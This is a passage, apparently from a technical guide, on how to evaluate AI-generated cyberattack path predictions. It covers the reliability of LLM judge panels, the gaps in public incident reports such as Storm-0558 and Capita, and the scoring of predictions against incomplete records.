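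Suppose two people who know the hospital's network separately list ways for an intruder to reach the file server, and a colleague tests each route and keeps those that work. The first person has 12 working routes and the second has 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second person found 6 of the first person's 12, which is half. If she also found half of all the routes that exist, her 10 are half of 20. In general, if the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ routes and share *m*, the estimated total is

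N = n₁n₂ / m

and the estimated number that both people missed is

(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m

Here the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Between them, the two people found 16 different routes, so they probably missed about 4. The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. If they had 5 routes in common instead of 6, the estimated number missed would have been 7.

The formula assumes that the two people search independently, so that a route on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false, because some routes are easier to think of than others. Suppose 20 routes exist, and each person has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the ten obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the ten obscure ones. Each person then finds about 10 routes, and about 8 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 12.5, so the two people would conclude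 that their combined list of 12 is almost complete, when it is missing 8 routes.

The formula can also err in the other direction and exaggerate how many routes the experts missed. This happens if one expert concentrates on cloud services and the other on office computers, because their lists will have few routes in common. It also happens if they describe one route in different words and the analyst counts it as two, or if nobody removes the routes that don't work. Experts with different backgrounds help with the first problem, as long as each considers the whole network.

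The estimate gives the number of missing routes but does not identify them. It is most useful as a reason to keep looking, because a high estimate shows that the combined list is a poor answer key, while a low one may only mean that the experts think alike. A language model is a doubtful choice as the second searcher because it learned from text that security experts wrote. It will tend to find the same routes as the experts, and the overlap will make their list look more complete than it is.

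## Using other language models as reviewers

Developers often have language models review attack paths because experts can't keep up with the volume. ThreatForest, the Amazon tool that generates attack trees from source code, produced 84 threat statements, 100 attack trees, 1,683 technique labels and 1,684 suggested defences for seven sample applications. Scoring these outputs on every quality Leo and colleagues wanted to measure takes about 9,400 judgements. An expert spending one minute on each would need about 157 hours, and would have to start again after each change to the tool. ThreatForest's published scores therefore come from a panel of language models.

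### How the panel scored ThreatForest

The panel used 16 scoring dimensions. Fifteen have five levels: excellent (1), good (0.75), acceptable (0.5), poor (0.25) and unacceptable (0). The sixteenth, for technique labels, has two: good (1) and bad (0). Two of the dimensions for attack trees cover feasibility (whether the techniques are realistic and whether the steps follow logically), but none of the 16 covers how often attackers take such a path.

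Three raters scored each item, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had also written the threats and trees. One was instructed to score critically, one to penalise anything that did not fit the application's real software, and one to look for gaps and inventions. A fourth agent, the verifier, then took the middle score and could only confirm it or lower it by citing a concrete defect. For example, if the raters gave a tree "good", "good" and "acceptable", the verifier started from "good" and could lower the score if the tree named a database that the application lacks.

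This rule counters leniency, a common weakness of model judges, but the verifier can't raise the score when all three raters undervalue a sound but unusual step. A flawed step also keeps its high score if the verifier makes the same mistake as the raters, because it then has no defect to cite.

For comparison, Leo and colleagues had the same model read each repository and write everything in a single call, including the technique labels. The same panel scored both versions:

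| What the panel scored | Dimensions | ThreatForest | Single model call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat statements | 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 6 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Technique labels | 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Suggested defences | 4 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| All dimensions | 16 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Most of ThreatForest's output falls between "acceptable" and "good", but most of its labels are bad. The overall score barely reflects this because labels are one of its 16 dimensions. If every label had been wrong, the score would have dropped only from 0.63 to 0.61.

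The single call was also cheaper, at $1.33 per application against ThreatForest's $7.78, but it produced only 87 attack steps on average, compared with 240. Leo and colleagues conclude from the label scores that ThreatForest's weak point is the separate text-matching model that chooses its labels. The gap is large enough to make this likely, but the comparison has two problems. First, they describe the two sets of labels as applying to the same attack steps, but the single call wrote its own steps, and a model that writes a step and names its technique together may favour steps that fit well-known techniques. Second, as they acknowledge, the panel ran on the same model that chose the single call's labels, so it may have accepted some because it would have made the same choice. A cleaner test would have the model label ThreatForest's existing steps, and have people judge both sets of labels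 without knowing which was which.

### From an attack step to a wrong label

One of the seven applications is a chatbot that stores its conversations in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. In one threat, an insider with access to the database copies personal data out of it. The attack tree for this threat begins with "Insider holds IAM permissions to DynamoDB" (IAM is Amazon's access control system).

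The text-matching model, ATTACK-BERT, compares this sentence with every technique description in ATT&CK and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity, the measure Grofsky used to compare threats. Here it picked Serverless Execution (T1648), which means running code through a cloud service. The panel was right to reject this label, because holding a permission is a precondition rather than something the attacker does, so no technique fits.

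ThreatForest leaves a step unlabelled if no technique reaches a similarity of 0.3, but 1,584 of the 1,585 steps that were not preconditions had a technique above this threshold. Preconditions account for only about 100 of the 1,683 labels, so they explain little of the low score.

A later step in the same tree, in which the insider scans the table of past chats, received the label Chat Messages (T1552.008). The panel accepted the label as a defensible match, but only its name fits. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* defines this technique as looking for passwords, keys and similar secrets that people have shared in chat services, and distinguishes it from reading stored chat logs. The insider reads stored logs, looking for personal data. The entry on messaging applications in MITRE's *Data from Information Repositories* is a closer match. It covers searching chats for valuable information and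 belongs to a different tactic, Collection.

One example can't show how often the panel made this mistake, but any such mistakes carry over into later results. Leo and colleagues used the 457 labels that the panel had accepted as an answer key for comparing text-matching models. They also used the panel's verdicts to train a program that filters out bad labels. The program's precision of 76 percent measures agreement with the panel, so accepting Chat Messages for this step would count as correct.

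### What the agreement figures measure

The three raters gave the same verdict on 90 percent of the labels, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.78. This is good evidence that the low label score isn't noise. But the raters are one model with three sets of instructions, so their agreement is closer to one expert answering three times than to three experts agreeing. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the labels they agree on are right.

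Leo and colleagues therefore had a model from another family score 56 of the items without seeing the panel's scores. On the five-level dimensions, its scores were within one level of the panel's in 97.6 percent of 210 judgements, but matched exactly only about half the time. One level is a generous margin because a judge that always answered "good" would be within one level of every "excellent", "good" and "acceptable".

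The second judge was generally more lenient than the panel, and their scores differed by 0.13 on average. If the second judge gave the higher score in nearly all cases, a 0.65 from the panel would be about 0.78 from the second judge. That difference is larger than the overall gap of 0.05 between ThreatForest and the single call. Because the same panel scored both systems, their ranking might stay the same under a different judge, but the description "between acceptable and good" might no longer apply.

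The panel and the second judge agreed on 12 of 14 technique labels. With so few labels, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 57 to 98 percent.

Leo and colleagues take the second judge's leniency as a sign that their panel doesn't inflate scores. But it shows only that the panel is stricter than the second judge. The panel could still be inaccurate, and both could be too generous.

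### Why judges can be wrong together

If several judges make their mistakes independently, they will rarely all make the same one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether language models meet this condition. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

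n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise n above 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Using models from different companies helped little. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most closely correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. A second judge from another family, like the one Leo and colleagues used, is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

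These figures may not apply to attack paths. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, and newer models may make less similar errors. The formula also uses the correlation between models' errors, which can't be calculated without an answer key. ThreatForest has no answer key, so its kappa of 0.78 can't show how many independent opinions the panel provided.

Model judges can also share a standard that people don't hold. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human scores for answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. When scoring whether the language was acceptable, models correlated with one another about as well as people did (both 0.36), but models and people correlated at only 0.21. When scoring whether an answer met requirements that a reader could verify, models and people correlated at 0.42, close to the 0.47 between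 people. Agreement among models was therefore a better guide to human judgement when the requirements could be verified.

Some evidence is more favourable to model judges. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked a model judge and human experts to compare pairs of research reports, a task with no correct answer. The judge agreed with individual experts 68 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other only 58 percent of the time. The test used only ten pairs, but it suggests that a model can substitute for an expert's opinion about as well as another expert can. However, an expert's opinion about an attack path may itself be wrong.

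### What the human review contributed

The abstract of the ThreatForest paper mentions expert review, and its conclusion says the scores came from a panel "under SME verification" (subject-matter expert). The method section explains more clearly that each score from the panel went into a queue where an expert could confirm or correct it. Leo and colleagues call this a confirmatory review and state that the published numbers did not depend on it.

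Leo and colleagues don't report how many items the experts reviewed, how many scores the experts changed or how closely they agreed with the panel. The experts' corrections are still being collected for a later dataset. Human review is a sensible plan for catching the panel's mistakes, but it provides no published evidence that the scores are right. Leo and colleagues accept that blind spots shared by both model families could remain, and rely on this later review to find them.

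### Model judges compared with people

Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset*, tested four models on 147 technique labels. Two researchers had already checked the labels and settled their disagreements to produce an agreed set of verdicts. The models received the same scoring rules and MITRE's official definitions. The best model, Qwen3.6:27B, reached a kappa of 0.80 against the agreed verdicts, compared with 0.67 between the two researchers before they settled their disagreements.

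This doesn't mean that the model was better than the researchers, because each researcher was compared with one colleague's first opinion, whereas the model was compared with a settled answer, which contains fewer individual mistakes. Mukherjee and colleagues measured this advantage in their own data. On the requirements that a reader could verify, comparing models with the average of three people instead of with individuals raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, enough to make the models look better than people.

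The mix of right and wrong labels also affects how informative a judge's accuracy is. Das and colleagues corrected the faulty labels and ran the models again. Of the 138 labels that remained, 132 were fully supported and six partly supported. The models gave the right verdict on 91 to 94 percent, but a judge that accepted every label would have scored 96 percent. The test before correction is more informative because it included labels that a judge should reject. Das and colleagues conclude that models can help reviewers find inconsistencies but that experts are still needed.

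Microsoft's *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported higher agreement between a model judge and experts. Models read articles about cyberattacks and wrote accounts of who was responsible and what the root cause was. A GPT-4o judge received the original article and scored each account from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Experts reviewed the judge's verdicts on about 100 articles and explained where they disagreed, and the researchers revised the judge's instructions over two rounds. Agreement then exceeded 95 percent.

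The revisions probably improved the judge, but the 95 percent figure may overstate how well it would do on new articles. Chen and colleagues don't report a final test on articles that weren't used in the revisions. The experts also saw the judge's verdicts and reasons before responding, which makes agreement easier than if they had scored the accounts themselves. Their agreement with the judge was therefore not independent, and the same is true of the experts who discussed web attacks until they agreed.

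A good score for a root-cause account is also weak evidence that the technique labels are correct. o3-mini received 4.6 out of 5 for the accuracy of its root-cause accounts, but only 35 percent of the techniques it named matched those chosen by Microsoft's analysts, and this was the highest precision of the four models.

### From judging a summary to judging a path

The judge in *CyberThreat-Eval* had an article to compare with each account, and model judges often do well when they have a reference like this. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported software flaws matched known ones, and agreed with two security researchers in 48 of 50 cases. In *SecRespond* (2026), three model judges and a security expert scored AI agents' responses to break-ins using the same detailed marking scheme. Their scores had a weighted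 kappa of 0.94, and the expert had not seen the judges' scores.

A model can still judge wrongly when it has a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judge models often disregarded the supplied answer when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. These conflicts were artificial, because the researchers had swapped in wrong answers, but an unusual intrusion could create a real one. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and marked answers to a Polish legal examination. Its marks for style were close to the human examiners', but it gave much higher marks for substance and missed many legal errors that they had found.

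The hospital path has no reference beyond the announcement of a ransomware attack. A model judge with a copy of ATT&CK can check whether the labels fit the steps, and with a description of the network it can also look for steps that wouldn't work. But it has only its general knowledge of ransomware to decide whether the intruder began with a stolen password, and that is also where the path came from. A verifier like ThreatForest's would find no defect to cite, because starting with a stolen password is ordinary, so the path would keep its high score even if the intruder never had one. The high agreement in *CyberThreat-Eval* is therefore not evidence that a model judge can tell how the intruder began.

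Using a model panel to decide what experts should review can hide the same kind of error. Khanom, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage*, asked models from four companies whether a network sensor could detect each of 210 techniques. They kept the answers for the 189 techniques on which at least three models agreed, and experts reviewed only the other 21. This saves a lot of work, but if one in ten of the agreed answers were wrong, about 19 errors would go unreviewed.

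The hospital analyst can reduce this risk by giving experts a random sample of the steps that the model panel accepted, along with the disputed ones. The experts should judge the sample without seeing the panel's verdicts. If they found that 8 of 40 accepted steps would not work on the hospital's network, the analyst could estimate that about 20 percent of all accepted steps would fail there, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 36 percent.

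## What public incident reports record and leave out

A public incident report can include a step of the attack only if the step left a trace, somebody kept the trace, an investigator understood it, and the organization that was attacked agreed to disclose the step. A reader then has to translate the report's text into technique names before comparing it with the predicted path. Each of these stages can lose details or introduce errors.

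### Steps that leave no usable trace

To measure the first loss, researchers need attacks whose steps they already know. Tan, Brierley and colleagues (2026) staged seven supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that victims then install themselves, for *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks*. Two of the seven used malicious Python packages with names close to those of popular ones.

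Tan and colleagues listed the attack steps from the malicious code and the log of the program that controlled the attacks. They then looked for those steps in 22 log files of 11 types that a defender would have, including records of running programs and network traffic. The best single type of log revealed fewer than 40 percent of the expected steps. Combining two complementary types revealed about 1.6 times as many, and which types they combined mattered more than how many. If that gain applies to the best single type, more than a third of the steps would still be missing.

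Three kinds of failure can leave gaps in the reconstruction of an attack. A whole phase may be missing because no log covers it. Investigators may see two events, such as a login to the file server and an earlier session on an office computer, but be unable to connect them. Or a trace may be ambiguous, because an intruder who spreads with Windows' own remote-login tools leaves much the same log entries as an administrator at work.

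Some of the loss may come from the coarse rules Tan and colleagues used to match log entries to steps, and a skilled investigator might recognise more. However, a real investigator starts without the list of steps, and many companies collect fewer kinds of log.

### Evidence that nobody collected

A step that would appear in a log goes unrecorded if the victim does not keep that log. This happened in 2023 to most victims of Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese state. The group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

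The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a log of access to mailbox contents, and it had written its own alert for unusual entries. Few if any other victims had this log. Microsoft turned the log on for the Commerce Department afterwards but could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. British victims lacked the log too, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

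Gaps like these can cause errors in an honest report. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had accessed its data on 21 June 2023, but audit logs later showed access on 6 June. The whole operation may also have started before the published date of 15 May, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

### The stolen signing key

The public record still does not explain the most important step in the Storm-0558 attack, which is how the group obtained one of the secret keys that Microsoft's login system uses to sign tokens. A token is a digital pass, and Microsoft's mail service admits anyone who presents a valid one. Storm-0558 used the key, which dated from 2016, to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open corporate and government mailboxes as well.

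Microsoft initially assumed, wrongly, that the group had used ordinary methods, either stealing passwords or breaking into people's devices. Following Microsoft's early advice, the British centre spent two days gathering victims' devices, especially iPhones and iPads, to look for stolen tokens. Microsoft did not discover that somebody was forging the tokens until 26 June, ten days after the State Department had raised the alarm.

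That left the question of how the group had got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) gave a detailed answer:

1. In April 2021, a system that signed tokens for consumer accounts crashed and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump.
2. A software fault left the key in the dump, where it should not have been.
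3. Staff moved the dump to a less protected network to investigate the crash, and scanning tools failed to notice the key.
4. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network, and so reached the dump.

Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to have a record of the theft, but it called theft of the key from the crash dump the "most probable mechanism". It presented the rest of its account as established fact, including the claim that the key was in the dump.

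On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the same page saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also corrected the second step, explaining that the software fault affected whether the dump could leave the protected network, not whether the key could be in it.

Microsoft was slow to correct its published account. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the company realised soon after publication that the account was inaccurate and admitted this to the board in November 2023, but it told the board early in the review that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers were relying on the account to judge whether the vulnerability had been fixed. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption, but still did not know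 how or when the group had obtained the key.

The two documents give slightly different impressions of the crash-dump theory. The board reports that Microsoft had come to consider it no more probable than other theories. In its correction, Microsoft keeps a broader "leading hypothesis" that the key left the protected network through some operational error and the group reached it through the engineer's account. These accounts can both be true if the key left in some form other than a crash dump. But the broader hypothesis also lacks direct evidence. The group broke into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021, but Microsoft connects that intrusion with the key mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the same group.

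The parts of the attack therefore have very different support:

| Step | What investigators established | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining the key | Neither how nor when | None that shows the theft |
| Forging tokens | The group signed its own tokens with the 2016 key | The signatures, and the group's signing program, which Microsoft obtained |
| Opening corporate mailboxes | Microsoft's mail system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key | The flaw in the software |
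| Copying email | The group did so through the web version of Outlook | Access logs and data from a server that the group had rented |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also tried to recreate the attack. Without the key, it could not forge a token, so it generated legitimate ones and tested only the copying of email. A later examination of the group's tools confirmed that this part of the reconstruction was accurate. Such confirmation is rare, but the trial still could not help with the missing step.

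A prediction of the crash-dump route would have looked correct for six months, but since March 2024 these two documents have not been enough to tell whether it was correct. An analyst who grades predictions against an incident report should therefore record the report's date and how well the evidence supports each step, and should allow "unknown" as an answer.

### Capita and Marks & Spencer

Investigators may also know more than they publish. When the board asked Microsoft about its plans to correct the September account, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. Laws and contracts limited what Microsoft could tell the government about victims without their consent. The board also withheld sources in its own report, where many footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized".

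Such details sometimes come out years later. Capita, a British outsourcing company that administers pensions among other things, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2023. In October 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) includes a timed account of the attack:

| Time in March 2023 | What the attacker did |
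| --- | --- |
| 22nd, 07:52 | Got in through a malicious file that an employee's computer had downloaded, then installed Qakbot, which steals information, and Cobalt Strike, a remote-control tool |
| 22nd, 12:21 | Logged in to another machine with an administrator account for the whole Windows domain |
| 23rd, 13:06 | Recovered passwords saved in browsers on the first computer |
| 24th to 28th | Explored the network and spread to other machines |
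| 29th, from 17:26 | Sent out data over the channel that controlled the infected machines, 1.76 GB in all |
| 30th | Sent out about 973 GB more, mostly with Rclone, a file-copying tool |
| 31st, 00:22 to 06:07 | Deployed ransomware and reset passwords, which affected 59,359 accounts |

Microsoft's incident responders had recorded much of this in a private report for Capita, completed on 19 April 2023. The ICO drew on that report and on Capita's own review from February 2024. A good record of the attack therefore existed within three weeks, but the public waited another two and a half years for this account.

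Even this record does not show how the attack began, because Capita could not confirm how the malicious file reached the computer. Microsoft's responders found no evidence of phishing in the employee's email and thought it most likely that the employee had unintentionally picked up the file from a website. They inferred this from the lack of phishing evidence, so it is less well supported than the timed steps that follow.

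Other facts changed during the investigation. In January 2024, Capita told the ICO that the incident had affected about 1.1 million people whose data it held for its own purposes and 2.9 million whose data it handled for clients. In September 2024 it revised these figures to about 0.6 million and 6.0 million, because the first had counted some people twice and the second had left out the pension services. A researcher who used the January figures would have understated the total by more than 2.6 million people.

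A report's purpose also affects which details it contains. The ICO had to justify a fine, so its report focuses on two failings: Capita did too little to stop an intruder from spreading and gaining privileges, and it took about 58 hours to isolate the first compromised computer, although an alert had gone off within minutes. The ICO states that its background account is not exhaustive, and it redacts some details, such as the names of security policies and of the forensic firm Capita hired.

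Much less is public about the April 2025 attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer. That July, the company's chairman, Archie Norman, told a committee of MPs that the attackers had got in by impersonating somebody and that a third party was involved, but he gave few details of what they did once inside. For Capita, the later steps are public to the minute, but there is only a likely explanation for the first. Researchers can check a prediction that the Marks & Spencer attackers began with impersonation against Norman's statement, but they may have to wait for a fuller account to check one about how the attackers spread, as they did with predictions about Capita.

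### Which intrusions people write about

Capita and Storm-0558 are also unusual in having detailed public accounts. Both attacks had large consequences, and an official body investigated each one. A small company that restores its files from backups may never publish anything, so public reports of ransomware mostly cover other kinds of victim.

Public incident reports probably overstate how often attackers make detectable mistakes, because attackers who are easier to catch are easier to write about. Microsoft believes that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's infrastructure had forced the group to use a simpler setup in 2023, which was easier to identify once somebody had noticed the intrusion. If the group had still had its more covert networks, the public account might have been less detailed.

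Report writers also favour novel attacks. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the security company Mandiant that traced only 0.2 percent of initial intrusions directly to supply-chain compromise. Yet *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 106 reports on three campaigns, and 61 of them cover just two supply-chain attacks, SolarWinds and the backdoor that somebody planted in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The collection was meant to cover a few campaigns in depth, so that count doesn't measure how often such attacks occur, but an ordinary break-in at a small business would not attract even 30 public reports.

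What an incident report includes also depends on who publishes it. The collection *AnnoCTR* (Lange and colleagues) shows this because it draws on the blogs of five security companies.

*AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues, 2024) labels the techniques mentioned in 120 of its reports. Among these, Zscaler's reports average about 57 technique mentions each, while Lab52's average only 18. Zscaler's reports are more than twice as long, which explains much of the difference. An attack can therefore appear to involve more techniques simply because a more thorough company wrote it up.

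These preferences also affect statistics about techniques. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) labels 83 reports from one publisher, The DFIR Report. Of the 114 techniques in those reports, ten account for about half of all the labels, and 27 appear only once. The ten include Remote Services, Data Encrypted for Impact, OS Credential Dumping and Phishing, all of which are on the hospital model's list of 20.

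However, these figures are shares of labels, not intrusions. A report that describes remote logins in five sentences adds five labels. The ranking also differs between datasets. Exfiltration Over C2 Channel is among the five most common techniques in the dataset by Das and colleagues, but not in Ryan and colleagues' top ten.

### Turning sentences into technique labels

Deciding which techniques a public report describes takes judgement, as the Capita account shows. One reader might label the first step Drive-by Compromise, ATT&CK's name for infection through a website, because the ICO calls this the most likely explanation. Another might leave it out because Capita never confirmed it. Both would list Exfiltration Over C2 Channel, although that channel carried only about 0.2 percent of the stolen data. A list of techniques would omit both the doubt about the first step and the channel's small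 role.

Much of the difficulty comes from what reports leave implicit. In about two-thirds of the technique mentions that Lange and colleagues marked, the text neither names the technique nor uses a close synonym. For example, a report may describe infected machines receiving commands to download and run another malicious program, and the reader has to recognise this as Ingress Tool Transfer, which means bringing tools into a victim's network.

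One person with cybersecurity experience labelled the techniques in all 120 reports. To see how far the result depended on that person, Lange and colleagues had a security professional label nine of the reports again. They compared the two lists for each report with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number. For two lists it equals

F1 = 2 × shared techniques / (length of first list + length of second list)

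The average was 54 percent, so two people who each listed 20 techniques for a report would have about 11 in common. Lange and colleagues do not regard this as a proper agreement study. They point out that the second person had no time for extended training, so the figure probably understates the agreement that people can reach. But many people who label a single incident report will have had no more training than that second person.

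Two people can find a similar number of techniques in a report without finding the same ones. In *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled the same 12 reports on APT29, a hacking group. One found an average of 21 techniques per report and the other found 24. Lists of those lengths could share 21 techniques or none. The paper therefore also calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the labels themselves, and concludes that the labelling was reliable. But the labellers looked for sentences with technical cues, such as names of malware and tools or suspicious file extensions, so they may agree well and still both miss a technique that a report describes in plain language.

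Ryan and colleagues put more work into reaching agreement. Two people each labelled one half of the reports, then checked samples of each other's work. They relabelled 981 sentences containing techniques with low agreement, checked another sample, and settled the remaining conflicts in a meeting. Their average agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.68, and 49 of the 114 techniques did not exceed their quality threshold of 0.7.

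The kappa figures for individual techniques are uncertain because the samples were small. The two samples contained 293 sentences, which would have about 286 labels at the dataset's average rate, or between two and three per technique on average. A single disagreement could therefore change a rare technique's kappa a great deal.

Widely used answer keys also contain errors. *CTI2TTP* reports "substantial annotation errors" in the TRAM collection of labelled sentences, including labels that the text doesn't support and techniques that the labellers missed. TRAM also covers only 50 techniques, so a correct prediction of any other technique has no label to match.

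### Several reports on one campaign

A technique missing from one report may appear in another. Haque and colleagues tested this with 90 reports on SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j, a campaign that exploited a flaw in a common software library. They ran 29 automatic labelling methods, some based on language models, on each report. They then pooled each method's results by campaign, counting a technique if the method found it in at least one report.

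Pooling reports raised the F1 score by about 26 percent compared with using single reports. Most methods stopped improving after 5 to 15 reports, and long, technical reports helped most. The best scores were 78.6 percent for SolarWinds and 54.9 percent for XZ Utils, so a good deal was still wrong or missing.

Pooling reports keeps every false label along with the correct ones. If a method wrongly finds a certain technique in 5 percent of reports, at random, the chance that it does so at least once across the 21 SolarWinds reports is 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66 percent. Counting only techniques that appear in two or more reports would remove many of these errors, but it would also remove real techniques that only one investigator noticed. Two-thirds of the techniques in the 90 reports appear five times or fewer.

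The answer key in this study was the set of techniques people had labelled across all the reports on a campaign, so a perfect score would mean that a method found everything the reports describe. If the SolarWinds intruders did something that investigators missed or did not publish, it is missing from the key, however many reports the researchers add.

Additional reports may also add no evidence, because writers copy from one another. Twenty articles repeating Microsoft's crash-dump account in late 2023 would have agreed, but all would have relied on the same mistaken page. If several accounts of the hospital attack appear, the analyst should first work out which authors examined the hospital's systems and treat the others as copies.

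## Scoring a prediction against a real incident

Suppose the hospital group publishes an incident report a year after the attack, and the analyst scores the model's list of 20 techniques against it. The report lists 12 techniques, and 8 of them are on the model's list. If the report is complete, then

precision = 8/20 = 40%

recall = 8/12 ≈ 67%

To interpret these figures, the analyst needs to know what a much simpler prediction would have scored. The weakest comparison is random guessing. If the catalogue has 200 techniques (the current one has 227), a random list of 20 matches, on average, a tenth of the 12 reported techniques, or 1.2. The chance that it matches 8 or more is about one in a million. The model is clearly better than random guessing, but a person with only general knowledge of ransomware would be too.

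### A list that anyone could have written

A fairer baseline is a list of the 20 techniques that appear most often in past incidents. Attackers make this baseline strong because they tend to reuse a fairly small set of techniques, as Huff and colleagues note from an industry analysis. Suppose it matches 7 of the 12. The model's gain is then one technique, which is a fifth of the possible improvement:

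(8 − 7) / (12 − 7) = 20%

Even that gain is weak evidence, because the two lists mostly overlap. Suppose they share 14 techniques, 6 of which match. Of the 6 techniques only on the model's list, 2 match, and of the 6 only on the baseline's list, 1 matches. A 2-to-1 result could easily be luck. If the model beat the baseline in 15 of 20 separate incidents, luck would be a poor explanation, since a fair coin gives at least 15 heads in 20 tosses only about 2 percent of the time.

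The analyst should choose the baseline before reading the report. The most common techniques differ between collections of reports, so choosing a collection afterwards can make the baseline look stronger or weaker. A list based on ransomware cases is appropriate here because the analyst knew that this was ransomware, and it is harder to beat than a list based on all intrusions.

The announcement had already disclosed Data Encrypted for Impact. Excluding it leaves the model with 19 predictions, 7 of which match the 11 remaining reported techniques, so precision falls to 37 percent and recall to 64 percent. The baseline also loses this match, so the model still leads by one technique.

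### When the report is incomplete

Scoring all 20 predictions against all 12 reported techniques gives the model 12 apparent errors. Some of these may be correct predictions if the attacker actually used 24 techniques and the report leaves out the other 12, perhaps because they left no trace or the hospital did not disclose them.

Let *P* be the number of predicted techniques, *R* the number in the report, *M* the number of matches and *U* the number that the attacker really used. If everything in the report is true, the number of correct predictions, *H*, lies within these limits:

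M ≤ H ≤ M + min(P − M, U − R)

At worst, the model predicted none of the missing techniques. *H* is then 8, so precision is 8/20, or 40 percent, and recall is 8/24, or 33 percent. At best, its 12 unmatched predictions are exactly the 12 missing techniques. *H* is then 20, precision is 100 percent and recall is 20/24, or 83 percent.

A single estimate requires an assumption about what the report omits. The simplest is that omissions are random, so that every technique the attacker used had the same chance of appearing in the report, whether or not the model predicted it. That chance is *R*/*U*, or one half. The 8 matches are then about half of the correct predictions:

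H ≈ M × U / R = 8 × 24 / 12 = 16

This gives a precision of 16/20, or 80 percent, and a recall of 16/24, or 67 percent. Recall is the same as before because the report is now a random sample of the attack, and the model should find the same share of a sample as of the whole attack. Precision doubles because half of the correct predictions had been counted as errors.

The precision estimate depends on *U*, which the analyst usually doesn't know:

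| Techniques really used | Possible precision | Possible recall | Precision if omissions are random | Recall if omissions are random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 40% | 67% | 40% | 67% |
| 18 | 40–70% | 44–78% | 60% | 67% |
| 24 | 40–100% | 33–83% | 80% | 67% |
| 30 | 40–100% | 27–67% | 100% | 67% |

Chance adds further uncertainty. For an attack that used 24 techniques, the estimated precision would have been 70 percent with 7 matches instead of 8, and 90 percent with 9.

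The assumption that reports omit techniques at random is also doubtful. The model learned about attacks largely from published reports, so it tends to predict the kinds of technique that reports mention. The techniques missing from the hospital's report are probably harder to see, and other victims' reports probably leave them out too. If the model predicted only 3 of the 12 missing techniques, *H* is 11, precision is 55 percent and recall is 46 percent. The error can also go the other way, because a report's writer may skip routine steps, such as looking up account names, that a model predicts every time. If the model predicted 10 of the missing 12, precision is 90 percent and recall is 75 percent.

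A fuller report makes it possible to test the assumption that the omissions were random. Suppose a regulator later publishes six more techniques. The model predicted two-thirds of the first 12, so if the omissions were random, it should have predicted about four of the new six. If it predicted only one, the estimate of 80 percent was probably too high.

The analyst can also narrow the limits by marking each prediction as confirmed, contradicted or not addressed. Suppose the report rules out three of the 12 unmatched predictions, for example by establishing that no stolen data left through a cloud storage service. At most 17 predictions can then be correct, so precision can't exceed 85 percent. But a prediction should be marked as contradicted only if the report contains evidence against the technique. Investigators who write that they found no sign of phishing may just not have had the old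 emails.

### How exact a match has to be

The score of 8 matches assumes that the analyst compares techniques. ATT&CK also has broader and narrower categories, and the same prediction could score like this:
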